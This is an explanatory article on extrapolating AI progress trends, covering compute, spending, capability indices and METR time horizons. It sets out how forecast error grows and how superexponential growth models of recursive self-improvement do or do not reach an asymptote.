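# Extrapolating steep AI progress curves, and whether to forecast past the point where they go vertical

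## The steep curves since 2010 and what "vertical" means

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster fits a curve to past measurements of a quantity and continues it beyond the last data point. The method has become common in artificial intelligence because several quantities have risen at a fairly steady rate for years: the computing power used to train a model, company spending on data centres, models' test scores, and the length of the tasks that models can finish. On an ordinary chart, some of these curves now look about to go straight up.

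One response is to follow such curves while they hold and make no forecasts past the point where they go vertical. This rule is appealing because it seems modest and lets forecasters use the data without guessing beyond it. Whether it is a good rule depends a great deal on what "vertical" means. People use the word for at least three things, and only one of them involves a date after which the curve itself provides no forecast.

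### Doubling times and logarithmic axes

The simplest of the steep curves is exponential growth, which is growth with a constant doubling time. If a quantity starts at A0 and doubles every D months, its value after t months is

A(t) = A0 × 2^(t/D)

Suppose a model can finish tasks that take a person one hour, and the length of the tasks it can finish doubles every six months. After one year it can finish four-hour tasks (1 × 2^(12/6) = 4), after two years 16-hour tasks, and after three years 64-hour tasks. The first year adds three hours and the third adds 48, although the doubling time stays the same.

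Exponential growth no longer appears to steepen on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log2 A(t) = log2 A0 + t/D, which is a straight line with slope 1/D. Forecasters take the logarithm of each measurement, fit a straight line through the results, read the doubling time off the slope and extend the line. Points that drift below the line mean growth is slowing, and points that drift above it mean growth is speeding up.

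The same slope appears in the literature in several units. A quantity that grows fivefold a year has a doubling time of 12 / log2(5), or about 5.2 months, and gains 0.7 orders of magnitude (powers of ten) a year.

### Four curves

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 milestone systems going back to 1952 and found that compute doubled roughly every 20 months until around 2010, and roughly every six months after that. The earlier rate is about the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years or so. They saw no sudden jump in compute around 2010, only faster growth as deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) took hold. The earlier trend is based on only 19 systems over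 nearly six decades.

Estimates of the later trend depend heavily on which systems are counted, particularly when the data cover a short period. Sevilla and colleagues also separated out a group of very large models, starting with the Go program AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute doubled only about every ten months. They acknowledged that they had picked the group's members by intuition and justified the choice afterwards. Earlier analysts had grouped all systems together. Amodei and Hernandez found a doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018, while Lyzhov found one of more than two years for 2018 to 2020, a sevenfold difference between adjacent periods.

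The trend has been steadier over longer periods. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, reports that compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. For a broader set of 428 notable models since 2010, Epoch AI reports growth of 4.4 times a year in its headline and 4.7 in its regression table, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 5.2. The earliest model in that set, a small vision network from May 2010, took 3.5 × 10^14 operations. Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, more than a trillion times as many.

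AI spending is growing more slowly and is harder to isolate. The usual proxy is the capital expenditure of the largest cloud companies, which covers everything they build, including warehouses. In Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, the combined figure for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle grows 70% a year from GPT-4's launch in March 2023, doubling about every 16 months, and reaches nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. A later Epoch AI fit to cash spending alone gave the same rate, but used only twelve quarterly data points. The newest figures are in line with this trend. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts the 2026 total for the same companies, excluding Oracle, above $720 billion. That is nearly three times the level two years earlier, close to the 2.9-fold increase that 70% annual growth would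 produce. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts over $210 billion for the third quarter alone, up 84% in a year.

Compute can grow faster than this spending for two reasons. Epoch AI estimates that the amount companies spend on a single training run grows 3.5-fold a year. Each dollar spent on chips also buys about 1.49 times as much performance as it did the year before. Multiplied together, these rates give 5.2-fold annual growth, close to the observed fivefold growth, though the match is rough because the two numbers cover different periods.

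Both of these curves measure what goes into AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is an attempt to measure what comes out. Any single test, or benchmark, stops being informative once the best models score near 100%. Epoch AI gets around this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale, using the models that have taken several of them to work out which are harder. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. As Epoch AI sets it out, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

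expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − B)))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), B is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that says how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. When C equals B the expected score is 50%. The fitting procedure estimates all three sets of numbers together from the scores alone, with no information about release dates or compute. Epoch AI then rescales the results by fixing two models as reference points: Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets a score of 130, and GPT-5 gets 150.

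Those two anchors are a convention, so the scale has no natural zero, and neither "twice the ECI" nor a doubling time for the index has any meaning. On an ordinary axis, the frontier has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). Models without that ability have improved by 6 points a year. The same straight line becomes an exponential if progress is measured by the ratio of expected score to expected shortfall, which is e^(α(C − B)). A 14-point gain multiplies that ratio by about 3 on WeirdML, a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, and by about 19 on ARC-AGI, whose slope is 0.21. Nothing in the data determines which of the two is the right way to measure progress.

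The last of the four curves tracks time horizon, which is easy to understand because it is measured in human working time. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure.

METR first measured or estimated how long people take to complete 170 tasks, mostly in software. Examples include picking the shell script out of four file names (three seconds), converting data from one format to another (56 minutes), and speeding up a trading simulation with custom code for graphics chips (eight hours). METR's own staff timed the shortest tasks. Outside professionals with about five years' experience did most of the others, with bonuses for finishing quickly. A task's length is the geometric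 mean (an average taken on the logarithmic scale) of the times for successful attempts, except for 21 tasks whose lengths the researchers estimated.

Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and the researchers mark every run a success or a failure. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and they fall fairly smoothly against the logarithm of length. So the researchers fit a logistic curve to each model's results:

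probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, σ is the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), β describes how steeply success drops off, and h is the number they want to estimate. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, the curve crossed 50% at 59 minutes and 80% at about 15 minutes. Finally, they plot each model's h on a logarithmic axis against its release date and fit a line. For 13 models from 2019 to early 2025, the doubling time was 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249. The 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 104 days, though Kwa and colleagues found the recent speed-up hard to distinguish from noise. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported from tests of public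 models that the abilities that matter for AI research are rising fast and have become harder to measure.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

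The slope of this curve is more certain than its height. METR (2026) gives error bars of about a factor of two in each direction for a single model, and wider ones for recent models, for which the tasks were becoming too easy. But an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line up or down on a logarithmic axis without changing the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the analysis. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The check did not cover one possible bias. If stronger professionals took the harder tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the measured doubling time would be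 too long.

### What people mean by "vertical"

Any exponential looks vertical on a linear axis if the chart covers enough time. If the top of the chart is set at the latest value, the curve was at half that height one doubling time ago, a quarter two ago, and an eighth three ago. Seven-eighths of the climb therefore always falls within the last three doubling times, which for frontier training compute is roughly the last 16 months. A chart that ended in 2022 would have shown the same steep rise, but on today's chart that rise looks flat. The bend's position depends on where the chart ends. If this is all "vertical" means, the advice to stop forecasting there is empty, because the curve would also have looked vertical on long charts ending in earlier years.

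If the doubling time keeps shrinking, growth is superexponential, and the trend curves upward even on a logarithmic axis. The time horizon's shorter doubling time among 2024 models (104 days, against 212 for the whole period) is the kind of evidence that would support this, as is the ECI's steeper slope since 2024, although the ECI counts differently because its trend is already straight on an ordinary axis. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, proposes using its method to detect such changes, among other uses. Epoch AI looked for acceleration across several measures and found it on three, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train against them. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, but there was too little early data to be sure.

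However, a doubling time that has shortened once, or even twice, will not necessarily keep shortening, and a few years of data are little to judge from. The doubling time for compute since 2010, for example, fell from about 20 months to about six and then stayed close to six for some fifteen years, so there was one break between two exponentials.

The distinction matters to the argument of *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reads the evidence as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. Naive extrapolation then implies superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. A one-off doubling of speed halves the doubling time,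 which makes the line steeper but keeps it straight. For the acceleration to compound, the faster research must produce AI that speeds up research again, and so on. This loop is called recursive self-improvement.

In the strictest sense, a curve goes vertical at an asymptote, a finite date at which it reaches infinity. Hyperbolic growth is the best-known example, though some superexponential curves never reach infinity. METR found that an exponential fit the time horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. This is evidence against an asymptote in that data, but only weak evidence about later models.

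Much of the dispute over forecasting past the vertical comes from switching between these senses of "vertical". On a plain exponential, small errors in the growth rate compound over a long projection, which makes forecasts gradually vaguer but sets no date at which forecasting must stop. Arguments based on AI improving AI depend on the shrinking doubling time. Anyone who names a date when the curve reaches infinity, or who holds that the curve itself rules out an answer beyond some date, must assume the asymptote. The claim that the world becomes unpredictable once machines outthink people doesn't depend on any of the three, because a plain exponential can cross a fixed level of ability too. That claim has to be supported by what such machines would do rather than by the shape of the curve.

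## Projecting a constant doubling time, and how quickly the error grows

A forecast from a plain exponential becomes less certain the further ahead it reaches, and a forecaster can estimate how fast. Most of the uncertainty comes from the doubling time, because a modest disagreement about it becomes a large one about where the curve will be in two years. In less than two years, METR has published several different doubling times for time horizons.

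### From a fitted line to a forecast

To project time horizons, a forecaster fits a straight line to their logarithms and extends it. The usual method is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The forecaster also has to choose which models to include and where to start the projection. A window that starts in 2019 averages over more history, while one that starts in 2024 responds faster if the growth rate has really changed. If the newest model sits well above the line, projecting from its own score carries its lead forward indefinitely, while projecting from the line assumes the lead will disappear.

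METR gets its intervals by bootstrapping. It draws a new set of tasks and runs at random from the existing ones, so some appear more than once and others not at all, then refits the curves. It repeats this many times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The interval shows how much the answer depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite. It doesn't allow for the growth rate changing after the last data point, which is usually what readers of the forecast worry about.

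### METR's doubling times, March 2025 to November 2026

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about seven months for models released since 2019. By August there were signs that it had shortened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gave doubling times of about 135 days for 2025 so far and 185 days for 2024, compared with 210 days historically. The post describes this as a fairly modest speed-up. Greenblatt had seen a reasonable case for eight-hour horizons by that summer, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours.

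METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. With the new suite, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 was 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161), down from 165 with the old one. For models since 2024, it was 89 days, down from 109. The long-run estimate stayed at 196 days, although it still uses the old estimates for models from before 2023.

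Little of this revision reflects new progress, because METR was mostly re-testing models it had already measured. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that this improves the suite.

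*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post about that update, estimated that time horizons were growing roughly tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) accounted for a sizeable share of compute spending. By November 2026 the slowdown hadn't arrived. Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, again about tenfold a year, and found that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

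The 27-hour figure should not be joined to the old series because it comes from a different set of tasks. METR's update added tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours on the earlier suite in February. Joining the two figures would misleadingly give a little over one doubling in nine months, or a doubling time of nearly eight months, which is less than half the speed that METR reports.

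Twenty-seven hours is still a usable place to start a projection, provided the doubling time is the only thing that varies:

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 270 hours | 2,740 hours |
| 131 days | METR, January 2026, models since 2023 | 186 hours | 1,280 hours |
| 7 months | Kwa and colleagues, March 2025, models since 2019 | 89 hours | 291 hours |

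At 40 hours a week, 2,740 hours is about 16 months of one person's work, and 291 hours is about seven weeks. The fastest and slowest rows differ by a factor of three after one year and a factor of nine after two. Some of that gap comes from the change of tasks, but the choice of time window alone can produce a gap as large. Within the January 2026 estimates, a horizon grows 13-fold in two years on the trend since 2019 and about 300-fold on the trend since 2024.

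The disagreement looks much smaller when stated in dates. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 6.2 doublings up from 27 hours. That takes some 22 months at the fast rate and 43 at the slow one, so the two forecasters expect year-long tasks in autumn 2028 and summer 2030. They differ ninefold on the horizon in late 2028, but by less than two years on when it reaches a given level. Dates are generally safer to quote from a steep exponential, and a forecast that gives only the level will sound more extreme, in either direction, than the disagreement warrants.

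### An error formula, tested on 53 technologies

Evidence from older technologies helps show how far to trust a projection like this. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how fast the error should grow, then checked the answer against the historical costs of 53 products, from transistors to Japanese beer.

They assume that costs follow a random walk with drift:

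y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the average change per year (the drift), and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. If K is 0.24, the estimate for transistors, the cost in a typical year is about 27% above or below what the trend implied.

In a random walk, each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so every shock is permanent, whereas with a fitted line, the year after an unusually good one is expected to be back near the line. The random-walk forecast therefore starts from the latest data point. The estimated drift is the total change over the last m years divided by m, so it depends only on the first and last values in the window. Farmer and Lafond found that this method gave more accurate forecasts on average than the usual regression, especially over short distances.

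A forecast τ years ahead can go wrong through shocks that haven't happened yet and through a wrong estimate of the drift. Each future year adds an independent shock with variance K², which makes K²τ after τ years. The drift, estimated from m yearly changes, has a variance of K²/m. But the forecaster applies the same wrong drift every year, so the mistake is multiplied by τ and its variance by τ². Added together:

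error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The τ²/m term arises because the drift is estimated from limited data, and it equals the τ term when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. Beyond that point, the error in the drift dominates, and the band on a logarithmic chart widens almost in proportion to time.

Time horizons go back about seven years, so m = 7 here. With the transistor value of K, a band of two standard deviations after one year runs from the forecast divided by 1.7 to the forecast times 1.7. The factor rises to 2.2 after two years and 4.1 after five. DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the set, has a K of 0.83. Its factors are 5.9 after one year, 14 after two and about 130 after five, by which point the projection is nearly useless. These figures treat K as known, but the forecaster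 has to estimate it from the same short series, which multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 1.5 when m is 7. With only three yearly changes the expression has no finite value, so trends fitted to a couple of years of data call for caution.

It is hard to say which K suits time horizons. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies were also noisier, and no technology in their set improved by anywhere near tenfold a year (the cost of DNA sequencing fell by a factor of about 2.3 annually). If that pattern extends to AI, a two-year projection should have a band at least as wide as the factor of 14, which is wider than the ninefold gap in the table. But METR's trend has been fairly smooth since 2019, which suggests that it is less noisy than DNA sequencing. The right K probably lies between what these two observations imply, but seven yearly changes are too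 few to determine it.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond started from each past year, estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes, forecast up to 20 years ahead and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened. The errors grew with distance about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted, apparently because good years tend to follow good years. Once they added a parameter for this and set it to 0.63, the predicted errors matched the actual ones over nearly the whole range. But they had chosen 0.63 to produce that match, and the average taken directly from the individual series was only 0.25. The backtest is therefore good evidence for how errors grow with distance, but weaker evidence for their exact size.

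Farmer and Lafond's results also make extrapolation look slightly more reliable than it is. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the full record, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster partway through one of those series couldn't have known it would be dropped. Even among the remaining technologies, progress tended to be slower than forecast more than 11 years ahead, where the data are thinner.

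The results favour long windows. Errors fell steadily as the researchers lengthened the window from four years to 16, the longest they thought worth showing. This is what we would expect if growth rates are mostly stable and short windows mostly pick up noise. A forecaster without any special knowledge of AI should therefore lean towards the longer trend. AI forecasters, however, know that the faster rate since 2024 has roughly held through a further year of new models and a new set of tasks, which a lucky run of two or three releases would not be expected to do. That justifies giving the faster rate a good deal of weight, perhaps most of it over the next year. Longer forecasts should give more weight to the slower rate, because a recent change in pace may not last.

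Forecasting from a supposed cause of progress instead of from time may reduce the error only slightly. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested forecasts of costs based on cumulative production, on the theory that producers learn by making things. These were only slightly better than forecasts based on time alone, and when one method missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount. Projecting AI scores against training compute instead of dates is a similar approach, and it may also bring little improvement.

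The formula also assumes that the underlying trend is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data and found that they matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Calculating the random error within one curve doesn't account for the chance that another curve is right.

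### When the last data point is itself uncertain

Farmer and Lafond's formula starts from a known value, such as this year's price, but the latest time horizon is much less certain than a price. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling every 3.6 months, going from the bottom of that interval to the top would take about 13 months.

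The interval is so wide because the suite had almost no tasks hard enough for the model to fail. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counts about 230 tasks between one second and 20-odd hours, and none over 30 hours. The lengths of the long tasks are often estimates. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that 29% of the whole suite uses an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. The original horizons were based mostly on tasks of eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

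With so few failures to work from, the statistical method also matters more. METR first reported a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR lowered this to 12 hours in March 2026 after finding a mistake in the regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. METR found that the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. The doubling time barely changed with the correction. Metavert gives 129 days for models since 2023 on the corrected fit, compared with the 131 days METR published in January.

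ErnestScribbler's reanalysis shows the same contrast. Doubling times moved by less than 10%, but horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for uncertainty in the human times widened the models' intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out when it averages completion times, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some professionals fail is harder than it looks from the successful attempts alone.

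When forecasting a date, an error in the measurement of today's horizon matters much less than an error in the measurement of its growth. A factor of 2.3 in the horizon is 1.2 doublings, which moves a milestone earlier or later by a little over four months at the fast rate and about eight at the slow one. That shift is the same whether the milestone is one year away or five, whereas the shift from an error in the doubling time grows with the distance to the milestone.

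That reassurance applies only to the kind of task METR tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses OpenAI's figures on its own internal work to argue that horizons there grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. A few months is a short period, but Naam disputes the slope, and all the checks on METR's slope so far have used METR's tasks.

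### Cotra's forecast of 24 hours

Ajeya Cotra made a forecast of this kind on 14 January 2026 and later explained it in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The best measured model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, so continuing that trend would give somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because the recent pace might have been faster, Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40.

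That forecast depends mostly on which period the trend is fitted to. At the rates METR had found on its old task suite, a time horizon of five hours grows in a year to 18 hours (the trend since 2019), 23 hours (since 2023) or 51 hours (since 2024). Cotra's median was almost exactly 23 hours, and 51 hours was outside the range from the 20th to the 80th percentile. When the new suite came out two weeks later, the figures for the trends since 2023 and 2024 rose to 34 and 86 hours.

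Opus 4.6 then came out two and a half months after the previous record-holder and scored 12 hours. By 5 March Cotra was calling the January forecast much too conservative. Cotra put little weight on the 12-hour estimate itself, given its wide confidence interval, and relied more on the results for individual tasks. Of 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler. With ten months of further progress to come, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could be measured at all.

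Comparing Cotra's forecasts with the 27 hours that METR reported in late November is again misleading, because the 27 hours come from new, harder tasks and Cotra was forecasting results on the old kind. The comparison makes the January median look excellent and the March revision look far too high. Cotra had warned in March that METR might struggle to create tasks of the old kind long enough to measure the models through the rest of the year.

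Starting from 12 hours in February, a 3.6-month doubling time gives roughly 90 hours by the end of December, and the old seven-month one gives roughly 34. Starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval, the fast rate gives about 40 hours and the slow rate about 15, the only one of the four results below 24. So Cotra was very probably right to call the first forecast too low, though we don't know by how much, and "over 100 hours" may have been a slight overcorrection.

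Cotra also doubts that the measure stays meaningful for much longer tasks. One person has to do a one-hour debugging job more or less in one go, because each step depends on the last, but a team can usually split a month-long software project into parts, and year-long projects are nearly always divided up. If large projects can always be split this way, an AI that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents assigning work to others. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because splitting up a large project well is itself a long task. Even so, a projection of 2,740 hours may describe a collection of shorter jobs and the effort of coordinating them. METR had little chance to observe this, because its tasks were all under 30 hours when the doubling times for 2025 were measured.

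## Growth faster than exponential, with and without an asymptote

The projections so far use a constant doubling time. If recursive self-improvement keeps shortening it, a fitted curve may reach infinity on a particular date. Forecasters usually model this with a single equation, in which a small change to one number can move that date by years or keep the curve from ever reaching infinity.

### The growth equation and its date

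Let A be the level of some capability. The equation is

dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the speed at which A grows, k sets the overall pace, and r describes how strongly that speed responds to the current level of A. When r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and the solution is the exponential A(t) = A0 × e^(kt). With k = 0.693 a year (the natural logarithm of 2), A doubles every year. When r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. When r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

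To solve the equation for r above 1, collect the A terms on one side, as A^(−r) dA = k dt, and integrate from A0 up to A:

A0^(1−r) − A^(1−r) = k(r−1)t

Because 1 − r is negative, A^(1−r) shrinks towards zero as A grows. A reaches infinity when that term vanishes, at

t* = A0^(1−r) / (k(r−1))

With A0 = 1 and k = 0.693, t* is 14.4 years for r = 1.1 and 7.2 years for r = 1.2. At r = 1 the denominator is zero, so t* is undefined.

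| r | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 7 years | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.95 | 6.6 | 20 | 52 | never |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | never |
| 1.1 | 2.05 | 10.3 | 70 | 765 | 14.4 years |
| 1.2 | 2.11 | 14.7 | 368 | 44 million | 7.2 years |

A curve can pass through infinitely many doublings in a finite time if each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, because those times add up to a finite total. With r = 1.1, the first doubling takes 11.6 months and each later one takes about 93% as long as the one before, so all the doublings together take 14.4 years.

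The curves in these rows are hard to tell apart early on. After two years, the curve with r = 1.2 is only 27% above the plain exponential, which is about how far transistor costs deviated from their trend in a typical year in Farmer and Lafond's data. A forecaster with two years of measurements could therefore easily be unsure whether the curve will reach infinity in five more years or never.

### Where the exponent comes from

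Recent models of recursive self-improvement borrow r from the economics of growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the derivation, which starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, represents the "stepping-on-toes" effect, in which researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make only 1.6 times as much progress. The exponent β, which is above zero, represents "fishing-out", the tendency of good ideas to get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, every doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29%.

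With a fixed number of researchers, technology in this model grows more slowly than an exponential. Jones explained the exponential growth of real economies by a growing population, which supplied more researchers. AI could supply them much faster. Let A now stand for an AI system's computational efficiency, meaning how much work it does per unit of compute, and let C be the compute devoted to AI research. The supply of AI labour is then L = CA, and substituting it into Jones's equation gives

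dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this is the growth equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β. The curve has an asymptote if λ is larger than β, which roughly means that extra AI researchers add to progress faster than progress uses up the easy ideas. With λ = 0.7 and the same pace as before, the curve reaches infinity in 7.2 years if β is 0.5 and in 14.4 years if β is 0.6, and it is a plain exponential if β is 0.7. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to several linked sectors, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive, and finds that automating research can offset the diminishing returns.

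Nobody can measure these exponents to within 0.1. Tom Davidson, who works on such models at the research group Forethought, asks the empirical question of how many times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress speeds up only if the answer is above 1. Some papers call this number r too, but it isn't the exponent in the growth equation. If λ is 1, it equals 1/β, so an answer of 2 means β is 0.5 and the exponent is 1.5.

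Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, found that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which suggests that the ratio of the two growth rates is above 1. But the estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* have ranges that span 1, and the post warns that the data on research inputs and outputs are very imperfect. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, frequent measurements of software research are rare. The evidence therefore favours acceleration but is far too weak to fix a date.

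The step L = CA also assumes that copies of an AI system add up in the way that researchers do. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper by Davidson and a co-author, one critic argued that copies share the same blind spots, while each human hire brings different training and ideas, so a large company staffed by clones of one engineer would be brittle. The co-author replied that copies can retrain and work on different problems, and that a laboratory hiring from a limited pool has to accept weaker and weaker candidates, while one that copies its best researcher does not. In Jones's equation, this is mostly a disagreement about λ. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, was more optimistic than either. Solomonoff expected a machine n times as large to be much more than n times as productive, because the parts of one large machine can share everything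 they know in full detail. That would put λ above 1, outside the range that Jones's model allows.

### Superexponential growth that never reaches infinity

In the growth equation, every curve that outruns all exponentials also has an asymptote. Ord shows that this is a result of choosing a power of A. Suppose instead that growth is any function of the current level, dA/dt = f(A). Climbing a small distance dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb takes

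t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A0 to infinity

If f stays positive, the curve has an asymptote exactly when this integral is finite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. For f(A) = kA^r, the integral gives the date formula above.

Some superexponential growth fails the condition. If f(A) = A log A, growth is faster than any exponential, but the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which increases without limit. A therefore stays finite at every future date, even though its doubling time shrinks towards zero. The formula is A(t) = A0^(e^t), so the number of doublings grows exponentially. Starting from 2 and measuring t in years, A is 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and about 27 quadrillion after four.

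The range of functions that behave like this is narrow, since A × (log A)^2 already produces an asymptote. Ord thinks A log A could arise naturally. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another, total progress is proportional to A log A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred the same formula in a 2003 exchange, partly because it avoids an asymptote. According to Ord, Kurzweil found it hard to see how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". Kurzweil did the most to popularise the word "singularity", but his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) doesn't forecast one in the mathematical sense, because the growth it predicts looks vertical but remains finite.

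Rising growth rates are also weaker evidence for an asymptote than they look. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continues, the measure grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It increases more than a thousandfold in the first year but remains finite at every date. METR's estimates of the time-horizon doubling time have fallen from seven months to 3.6, but even if they kept falling for years, that alone wouldn't establish an asymptote.

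### Generation time

All these equations assume that each improvement feeds back into research immediately. In practice, developers have to train a model, put it to work on research, and use the results to build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and argues that it determines whether an asymptote is possible.

Suppose every trip takes the same time. The level after each one is then the old level plus a gain:

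A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

If each step adds f(A) = A² to the current level A, a starting level of 1 becomes 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. In the continuous equation dA/dt = A², the same starting level reaches infinity at t = 1, when the step-by-step version has only reached 2. The step-by-step version never reaches infinity, however steep f is, because only finitely many steps happen before any date and each adds a finite amount.

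An asymptote therefore requires the loop to get faster. Let T(n) be the duration of the nth loop and ΔA(n) the gain from it. Ord's theorem is that A has an asymptote if and only if the sum of all the T(n) is finite and the sum of all the ΔA(n) is infinite. The first condition means that infinitely many loops fit into a finite time, and the second means that those loops together raise A above any given level.

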